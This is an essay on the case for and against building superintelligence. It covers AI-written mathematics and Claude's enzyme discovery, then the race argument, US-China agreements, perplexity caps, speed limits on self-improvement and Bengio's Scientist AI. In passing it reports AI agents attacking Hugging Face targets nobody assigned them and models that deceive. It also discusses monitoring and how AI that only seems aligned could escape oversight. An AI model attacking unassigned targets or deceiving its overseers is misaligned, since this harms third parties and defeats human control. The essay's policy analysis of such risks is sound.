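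In 2024 these benefits were all forecasts. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. They include claimed solutions to the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and to a question in operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

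OpenAI supplied many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean version is good evidence that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and it doesn't require trusting OpenAI. But mathematicians still have to assess the assumptions and decide whether the result matters, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains. The remaining proofs need ordinary review, which can take years. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group did not endorse the findings.

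Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean check (Infobae, *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, which would be remarkable, but he wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem it fails on.

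A correct proof may also be less original than it seems, which Lean can't detect. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented a smaller set of results, each with a Lean proof, and estimated that finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total. Scientific American reports that one of the results, on packing balls in spaces of very high dimension, depends on an argument that a researcher named Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that OpenAI's paper presented the argument as its own.

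Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that AI's progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. It may, but Amodei's bottlenecks matter least in pure mathematics, because a proof needs no cells, patients or new data. The manuscripts are therefore decent evidence that AI can do research, but weak evidence about how soon it will cure diseases. Even in mathematics, too few people can now read the results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

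### Claude and the enzyme system

Biology is a harder test. In September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery Claude made with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out twenty cases worth a closer look. One agent noticed a row of short repeated sequences in viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein. The layout resembles CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Anthropic named the system ART.

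So far, Anthropic has done the checking itself. Its scientists built the system in the laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. The headline goes too far in calling ART a gene-editing tool, since nobody yet knows what it does. Earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claims only that the wider system, including the repeats and the extra protein, is new (The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The company published the work as a preprint, before outside scientists had reviewed it. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing", but Anthropic released his remarks. Amodei called the finding "preliminary" while telling the UN Security Council that it might have uses in gene therapy.

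Then Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the credit. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported him as saying that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. According to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı*, he had studied the system for four years without publishing and had used Anthropic's models regularly for three. He asked whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or drew partly on what his team had typed in. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its biologists could not see records of that input. No one has independently confirmed either account.

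The dispute matters more to Mestre than to the argument about benefits. If Claude worked unaided, it took a day to do a search that would take an expert weeks or months, and it found something that specialists considered worth years of study. If it drew on Mestre's findings, the search was still fast, but the discovery may not have been original. In either case, finding out what ART does will be the slow part, because it requires laboratory experiments.

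### From discovery to treatment

ART is a long way from being a medicine. Researchers would have to understand it, turn it into a tool, choose a disease to treat, and test the treatment in animals and then in people. A regulator would have to approve the treatment, and somebody would have to manufacture it and get it to patients. AI can probably speed up the early steps far more than the late ones.

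Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and it takes a huge study to weigh such a small benefit against the side effects. Regulators move faster when a treatment works well, as when they approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He thinks a delay of about a year per drug is compatible with his forecast.

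The vaccines are a favourable example because the virus was spreading quickly, so the trials soon showed who fell ill and who didn't. A powerful drug can be tested on fewer patients, but that does little to shorten the trial when a disease takes decades to develop. This affects two of Amodei's boldest predictions, that Alzheimer's will be prevented and that lifespan will double. For ageing, he hopes researchers will find reliable biological markers that show early whether a drug works. They would first have to establish that the markers predict how long people live.

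Slow clinical trials weaken the forecast more than the argument about delay. Even if a trial takes five years, a cure that AI finds a year later still reaches patients a year later. This may not hold when trials are already short of patients, doctors or money, because faster discovery then mostly adds to the number of drugs waiting to be tested.

### Whether narrower AI would be enough

Critics can accept all these benefits and still deny that superintelligence is needed to get them. DeepMind's AlphaFold only predicts protein shapes and has no plans of its own. Amodei cites it as proof that AI can solve important biological problems, but concedes that it is "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". A critic can reasonably ask for more tools like it. Bostrom thought that specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a limited set of problems, might be feasible, whereas a general one would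 make plans on its own initiative. Some researchers want to go further and design systems with little or no agency.

Defenders answer that AlphaFold sped up only one step in drug discovery. Knowing a protein's shape doesn't tell a researcher whether blocking it with a drug will help a patient, or whether the drug will damage the liver. Developers also trained AlphaFold on structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and many problems have no such collection of data. Somebody has to choose the next problem, gather the data and build the next tool. An AI that could do all this would speed up every field, including those where nobody has yet thought of a useful tool to build.

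This is a good argument for general research ability, but a weaker one for superintelligence. Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up if there were "a lot more talented, creative researchers", and his examples are discoveries that people made, so they support building many AI scientists about as good as the best human ones. He also argues that other factors limit progress once intelligence is very high, which is a reason to expect less from each further increase. Curing some diseases may require insights that no person would ever have, but he offers little evidence about which diseases those are. The AI used in the enzyme search falls well short of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

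But stopping at that level would be difficult, because an AI that can do research in every field can do AI research, and its owner would have to decide not to use it to build a stronger one. It could also speed up harmful research. Bostrom's list of what a superintelligence would probably develop includes weapons capable of disarming a nuclear power. A collection of narrow medical tools would bring progress more slowly, but people could choose which fields to accelerate.

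### Poverty and climate change

The benefits argument is weakest where people already know roughly what to do. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft chapter for a book on AI ethics, quotes Altman's promise of "fixing the climate" and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's prediction that AI will solve world hunger and poverty. It argues that these are largely coordination problems, which require many parties to stop acting in their own short-term interest. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone and arrive in time, and there may be no such solution. The chapter also expresses doubt that present methods can produce the scientific creativity that superintelligence would need. The results of 2026 make that doubt harder to sustain, but the coordination objection doesn't depend on it.

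Amodei concedes much of this objection. He is less confident about ending poverty than about inventing cures, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to solve with intelligence than technical problems are, and he does not want governments to hand their economic policy to an AI. He also admits that many existing health measures have never reached everyone who needs them, which is the best evidence for the objection.

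He responds mainly that better technology can reduce how much cooperation a problem requires. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment every time they catch it, and a single-dose vaccine would make eradication far simpler. Mobile phones spread across sub-Saharan Africa through markets, with little help from philanthropists. If clean energy and carbon removal became cheap enough, governments would have less to argue about. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

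This works best when the political obstacle is cost. It does much less when somebody profits from the problem, as a corrupt official does from a badly run health service. It is also weaker for growth than for health. Amodei's "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per head in five to ten years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000, income would reach roughly $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so it would come close to China's level only at the end of that period. Subtracting population growth would make it later still. He acknowledges that automation could make it harder for countries to industrialise if they have not already done so.

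Timing also matters for climate change, because training and running AI uses a great deal of energy now, while the clean technology it might produce would come later. The draft chapter cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who favoured investing fully in AI data centres because he expected the world to miss its climate goals anyway. This is a bet that the technology will arrive before the damage does, and that governments that have been slow to use existing clean energy will adopt the new kind faster.

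## The case that someone will build it anyway

A developer who doubts that the benefits of superintelligence justify the risk may still have a reason to build it. The argument goes:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence whatever we do.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. So we should build it.

Someone who would gladly see superintelligence banned everywhere could accept every step of this argument, which is why it has persuaded people who are frightened of the technology. But the conclusion also requires that a careful developer make things better by joining in, and one more competitor may make all the developers less careful.

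### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get start-up pay if the project worked. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces it in full.

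Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable or that Google was the wrong company to build it. Musk had his own reasons. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he testified that OpenAI essentially came out of a discussion with Google co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for caring more about humanity's survival than AI's. In a 2016 email that Tom's Hardware quotes, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

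The founders soon had similar doubts about each other. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and co-founder Greg Brockman. He reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and told him that the structure under negotiation could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement. DeepMind's founders had sought an ethics board with control over any AGI they built. Everyone involved thought AGI would be safer in their own hands than in somebody else's, which can't have been true for all of them.

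### Anthropic's version

Anthropic makes nearly the same argument about a wider group of rivals. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company calls its position "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that the founders thought AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, and were not confident that it would go well.

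In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. All three are reasons why a halt would be undesirable, but none shows that it is infeasible. The first is a reason for democracies not to stop alone, but if everyone stopped, no authoritarian state would build it first. Amodei also wants the United States to seek agreements with China on AI safety, so he must think some cooperation is possible.

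Amodei denies that his "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But a company can set an example from slightly behind, as thezvi argues against him, and Amodei concedes in a footnote that his approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. There is also a dispute about whether Anthropic once promised to stay behind. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises a post by a critic who claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early staff and investors the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models, such as Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. Even if it made no promise, it could have stayed second, which would have fitted the argument from example better than leading does.

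### Glover's bandits and Williams's chemist

People have long used "if I don't do it, someone else will" to defend work they think is wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) treats it as one of several arguments about how little a single act matters. He notes that most people don't take it very seriously in practice, but that it is hard to answer if only consequences count.

Glover's best-known example is about beans. A hundred villagers each have a hundred beans for lunch, and a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed no one, yet the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm, which is as much as if he had taken one whole lunch. Pomona College's *Ethical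 Theory Spring 2021* (2021) calls this the Principle of Divisibility.

That is a good answer to an engineer who says that one person among thousands makes no difference, but a weaker one to an engineer who says he would be replaced. If a bandit stays home and his cousin goes instead, the villagers lose just as much. So it matters how complete the replacement would be. The leading American companies are so close in progress that if one closed, another would probably reach the same capabilities within months. But a delay of months would still have some value, and the remaining companies would have one fewer competitor to fear.

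Kagan (2011) discusses a related case, in which many people together cause a harm that no single act seems to affect. He argues that some act usually does make a difference. If a butcher orders chickens by the crate, most purchases change nothing, but occasionally one triggers a new order, so each customer has a small chance of a large effect. The same could be true of engineers who leave an AI company. Most departures would change nothing, but occasionally one would delay a model or lead colleagues to leave too.

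Bernard Williams's example of George the chemist is closer to Anthropic's argument, because George's replacement would be worse than George. In the University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, George needs work to support his young family, and an older chemist can get him a job at a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but the older chemist points out that the laboratory will carry on without him and that the job would go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their results, would tell George to take the job.

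Williams thought this answer left out the important fact that people have projects and commitments of their own, as Pomona College explains, not just a general wish for good outcomes. George would spend his working life on something he opposes because another man would otherwise do it more enthusiastically. This objection is serious for an employee who thinks nobody should build superintelligence but joins a lab to make it slightly safer. It has less force against Amodei, who wants powerful AI for its medical benefits and isn't betraying his principles by building it.

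Even if George should take the job, it doesn't follow that he should found a laboratory. He would fill an existing vacancy, and he would help by being less productive than the man who would otherwise get the job. *George the Chemist* (Talanker, 2021) considers whether he could take the job to obstruct the research, which would mean hiding his views. Altman and Amodei, by contrast, set up new laboratories and tried to make them the best in the world. If George did the same, he would add to chemical warfare research, however good his safety record.

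### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) mathematically models what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much effort to put into safety. Safety work slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest skill after subtracting safety effort. The more safety work the winner has done, the lower the chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which is how much a team minds losing to another team. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

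"Racing to the Precipice" finds that more enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and that adding teams can do so too, especially when skill matters less than willingness to take risks. Surprisingly, it also finds that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

A simplified example with two companies shows how enmity works. Suppose a company values winning at 10, a rival's win at 4 and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is 10% if both are cautious, 20% if one hurries and 30% if both do. If there is no disaster, a company that hurries alone wins 80% of the time, and companies that make the same choice each win half the time. If both are cautious, each can expect 7 on average without a disaster, or 6.3 after allowing for the 10% risk. A company that hurries alone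 can expect 8.8, or 7.04 after allowing for the 20% risk. The table gives the results for one company.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Company is cautious | 6.3 | 4.16 |
| Company hurries | 7.04 | 4.9 |

Each company does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does, so both hurry and get 4.9 each, although they would have got 6.3 each if both had been cautious. Neither is stupid or wicked, and neither can fix the problem alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in game theory of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off.

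Suppose each company values the rival's win at 8 instead of 4. Caution is then the better choice whatever the rival does, although the technology is as dangerous as before. If the rival is cautious, caution is worth 8.1 and hurrying 7.68. If the rival hurries, caution is worth 6.72 and hurrying 6.3. With these odds, caution becomes the better choice once a rival's win is worth more than about 6.6. A founder who convinces his staff that a competitor would set up a dictatorship is therefore pushing them towards hurrying, whether or not he means to.

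People outside the companies may not care which of them wins. If so, only the risk of disaster matters to them, and they lose whenever either company hurries. If one company dropped out and the other then had no reason to rush, the public would do as well as if both stayed and neither hurried. The company that dropped out would get only 3.6, its worst result, so its reluctance to leave is poor evidence that the public needs it to stay.

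The numbers are invented, and real companies don't know their odds. More than two companies are also competing, so if one quit, plenty of competition would remain. But in the example both companies would gain from an agreement to be cautious, as long as each could check that the other was keeping to it.

### Whether the argument creates the race

Critics say the people who make this argument create the race they describe. The industry's history gives this criticism considerable support. The founders of OpenAI were motivated by fear of a Google monopoly, and people who left OpenAI later started Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence.

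thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complains that Amodei commits himself to racing on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. In that January essay, Amodei calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "turbulent and inevitable". A little further on, he criticises people who think that doom is inevitable, because the belief is false and self-fulfilling. The second half of that criticism applies to his own view. If every developer believes that powerful AI is inevitable, each will keep building it, and the belief will look justified.

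In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. He thinks that technology develops where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes what is profitable. He also points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race when Amodei called for it to slow down.

The charge is only partly right. Google already owned DeepMind, which would have kept working towards AGI even if Altman had never written to Musk. OpenAI and Anthropic probably changed only how fast the work went and how many companies competed. The fact that they helped to start a race doesn't mean that leaving it now would slow the others much. The history is better evidence against founding another careful laboratory than for closing an existing one.

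### Competition with China

Amodei's most important rival is China, rather than another company. In September, he wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me" and that China is the country most likely to overtake the United States. He named AI companies themselves as the next tier of risk.

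In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* goes further, arguing that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people and doesn't make that country a threat to others. But a government with overwhelming power might well use it abroad, which is also a reason to worry about an American lead.

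In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, said that whoever controlled a superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage over everyone else. But he also questioned whether it makes sense to talk about controlling one. If nobody can, it hardly matters whether an American or a Chinese company builds it first. The winner matters only if someone has solved alignment by then, and a race makes that less likely.

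How much China would gain from American restraint is partly an empirical question. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have already shown to work, and use some smuggled chips. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding finished models back for longer might even widen it.

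This weakens the claim that any slowdown would let China take the lead. It does not justify a permanent halt by the United States alone, because even a slow competitor will eventually overtake a country that has stopped.

### Whether everyone could stop

A halt that included China would avoid this problem, but each side would need to know that the other had stopped. Although software is easy to hide, the hardware for training frontier models is not, because training takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Satellite images show these buildings, and power companies know who their largest customers are. The chips are also hard to make in secret. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features.

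*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are being used for, which their location alone doesn't reveal. The chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and test whether the snapshots matched the record. They would also track new chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an undeclared stock. Inspectors would not have to trust the developer, but the scheme needs technical work and access to sites that governments regard as sensitive.

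In 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and would monitor runs above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep the hardware where inspectors could monitor it. The treaty would also ban research that made superintelligence easier to build or the rules easier to evade. People could keep using existing AI systems that were safe.

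The paper says this plan would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist. It also accepts that better training methods could undermine the plan. If researchers learn to do more with fewer chips, the limits on chips have to fall, and eventually inspectors would be looking for machines that fit in an ordinary office. The ban on research is meant to prevent such advances, but it would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, since research can be done on a whiteboard. Models that anyone can already download, like DeepSeek's, can't be recalled.

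Amodei's main worry is cheating. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports his view that agreements with authoritarian governments must deal with the risk that those governments secretly break them. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention does have inspections, and inspectors have overseen the destruction of all the stockpiles that its members declared. Neither treaty covers anything as profitable as AI, so an AI treaty would be harder politically than the comparison suggests. Cheating may be easier to detect, though, because a frontier data centre is far harder to hide than a germ-weapons laboratory.

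Chinese statements on this are mixed. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argues for slowing down and laying a foundation for safety rather than chasing quick success. He wants to avoid an arms race and set up an effective international institution, and he thinks the countries with the most advanced AI have the greatest responsibility to prevent reckless development. The interviewer was from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, so these views are evidently acceptable in public. But Zeng does not speak for the government, and China Daily notes that the views are not necessarily its own.

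The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023 and Zeng praises, calls for safety but opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Beijing could use the same language to oppose a treaty that kept China in second place. The stated aims of Alibaba and DeepSeek also leave no room for a halt. American export controls, which deny China the best chips, give it another reason for suspicion. Amodei wants to keep these controls and also wants an agreement with China. The controls preserve the American lead and give Washington something to bargain with, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would be harder for inspectors to follow.

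The United States and China held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. After Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei welcomed the incident channel in his November essay. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's runaway system for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either may train or let anyone inspect a data centre.

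## The case for building it only within limits

Many people in the field want very capable AI but don't want companies to build it without restrictions. OpenAI would cap how far AI may exceed people. Amodei would slow the rate at which it improves. Suleyman and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would restrict the kind of system anyone builds. A government could adopt all of these limits at once. They are milder than a conditional prohibition, which would ban superintelligence until developers had met certain tests, because they would let work continue.

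### Capping capability

In OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow. A developer would also have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

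*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, had already proposed using thresholds. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause when a model failed. Other developers would then pause related work too, and nobody would resume without adequate safeguards.

The cap is more unusual, because OpenAI would apply it even to a perfectly aligned AI, reasoning that something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control. Although a perfectly aligned AI would do what people want, people who couldn't follow its reasoning might be unable to tell it from an AI that only seemed aligned. They might also want to make decisions for themselves, not just get good results. A patient who signs every form a brilliant doctor hands her may get excellent treatment, but she isn't really deciding anything. Better tools for checking AI would help people tell whether it was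 aligned but do little to keep decisions in their hands, so a cap meant to protect their role in decisions could last much longer.

Altman seems to have both in mind. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, he expects monitoring and alignment to limit progress for now, but thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it wants AI to be. He calls this a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

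### Perplexity as a yardstick

A cap requires a way to measure capability, and OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for common requirements to replace voluntary promises, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalled the night in 2023 when he realised he would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in his lifetime. On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In chain-of-thought monitoring, developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

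A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If the mean probability is 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. If the mean is 1/4, the perplexity is 4, so a lower score is better. Because the mean is geometric, one very low probability raises the perplexity a lot. For example, a model that gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/32 also scores 8, because the product is 1/64 and its square root is 1/8.

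According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity on text it held back from training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, Pachocki writes, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the mean probability the models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be. Because a rise of about ten percentage points accompanied an enormous difference in ability, anyone enforcing a limit would need to measure very precisely.

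A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over the limits on computing power in MIRI's draft treaty. It would still apply if researchers learned to train an equally good model with few enough chips to stay within the computing limits.

But scores from different test texts aren't comparable, because some text is easier to predict. A score of 4 on poetry could be more impressive than 2 on computer code. OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, which most competitors can't see. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, while another treats it as a single token with a probability of 1/4. Both give the word the same probability, but the first has a perplexity of 2 and the second 4.

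Microsoft avoided both problems because it divides text the way OpenAI does and had access to OpenAI's test set. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a post in which Suleyman reported a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base. He suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which measures how well a model predicts a given amount of text, regardless of how the model divides it. Those companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of training.

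The score also doesn't reflect improvements developers make after the initial training. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts fixed text. If developers let the same model reason for an hour instead of a minute, it may solve much harder problems, but its score stays the same. thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models improved a great deal. A perplexity cap from 2023 would not have stopped most of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this weakness, and also that nobody knows the lowest possible score and that small improvements near it would mean larger leaps in intelligence.

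PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. Perplexity is also a strange way to measure AI "relative to people", because AI passed people on that measure years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people did worse at this task than even a small version of GPT-3.

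### Slowing the pace

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. He thinks AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had told them to attack. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

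He thinks the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn more from them. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This is reasonable, but the closer models get to being dangerous, the less time is left to study them, and a year-long project that starts six months before the danger arrives won't finish in time.

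He proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Developers give outside evaluators access like that of employees, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build its successor.

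Amodei's November essay sets out principles for legislation. He wants risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. According to ABC News, this pacing would mean blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That is close to OpenAI's second proposal.

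Amodei's proposed speed limit would be a waiting period before a new frontier model could help improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. Safety work is exempt.

The wait would limit how many times a year one model could help build the next. Suppose each generation of models took half as long to build as the last, starting at 160 days. Without a wait, the times (160, 80, 40, 20 and so on) would add up to 320 days, so in theory any number of generations could fit into one year. If each model had to wait 60 days before helping with the next, there could be at most six rounds a year, however fast the work went. With a 14-day wait, there could be at most 26.

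The wait would also give people time to examine each model. But it would not limit the size of each improvement, and older models could keep working on the successor in the meantime. Someone would have to decide which models count as new. Anthropic applies its rule to models that "advance the frontier", which would allow a long series of updates that each fall just short of that threshold.

### Restricting the design

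Suleyman would limit his "humanist superintelligence" to particular domains. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base has a perplexity score close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Microsoft is probably starting with a powerful general predictor and would have to impose the limits afterwards, by restricting what it learns to do and is allowed to do. This could still work, but permissions are easier to change than abilities. Suleyman now also talks about delivering "safe, contained, and aligned AGI" in the next few years, which sounds less like a set of specialised tools.

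In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" with broad knowledge but no agency. It would explain the world without acting in it or pursuing goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so when several theories fit, the system spreads its confidence among them. It isn't meant to please or imitate people. If a thousand web pages repeat a false claim, it should consider why people wrote it, with the truth of the claim as only one possible explanation.

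A Scientist AI could also check on ordinary AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high. The Scientist AI would need to make good predictions to do this, but it would not need goals.

But a developer can turn a very good question-answering system into an agent fairly easily. A short program could query it for the action that would best achieve some goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio's design would therefore need rules about how people use it. It would also face strong competition from agents, since customers pay for AI that books flights or fixes code.

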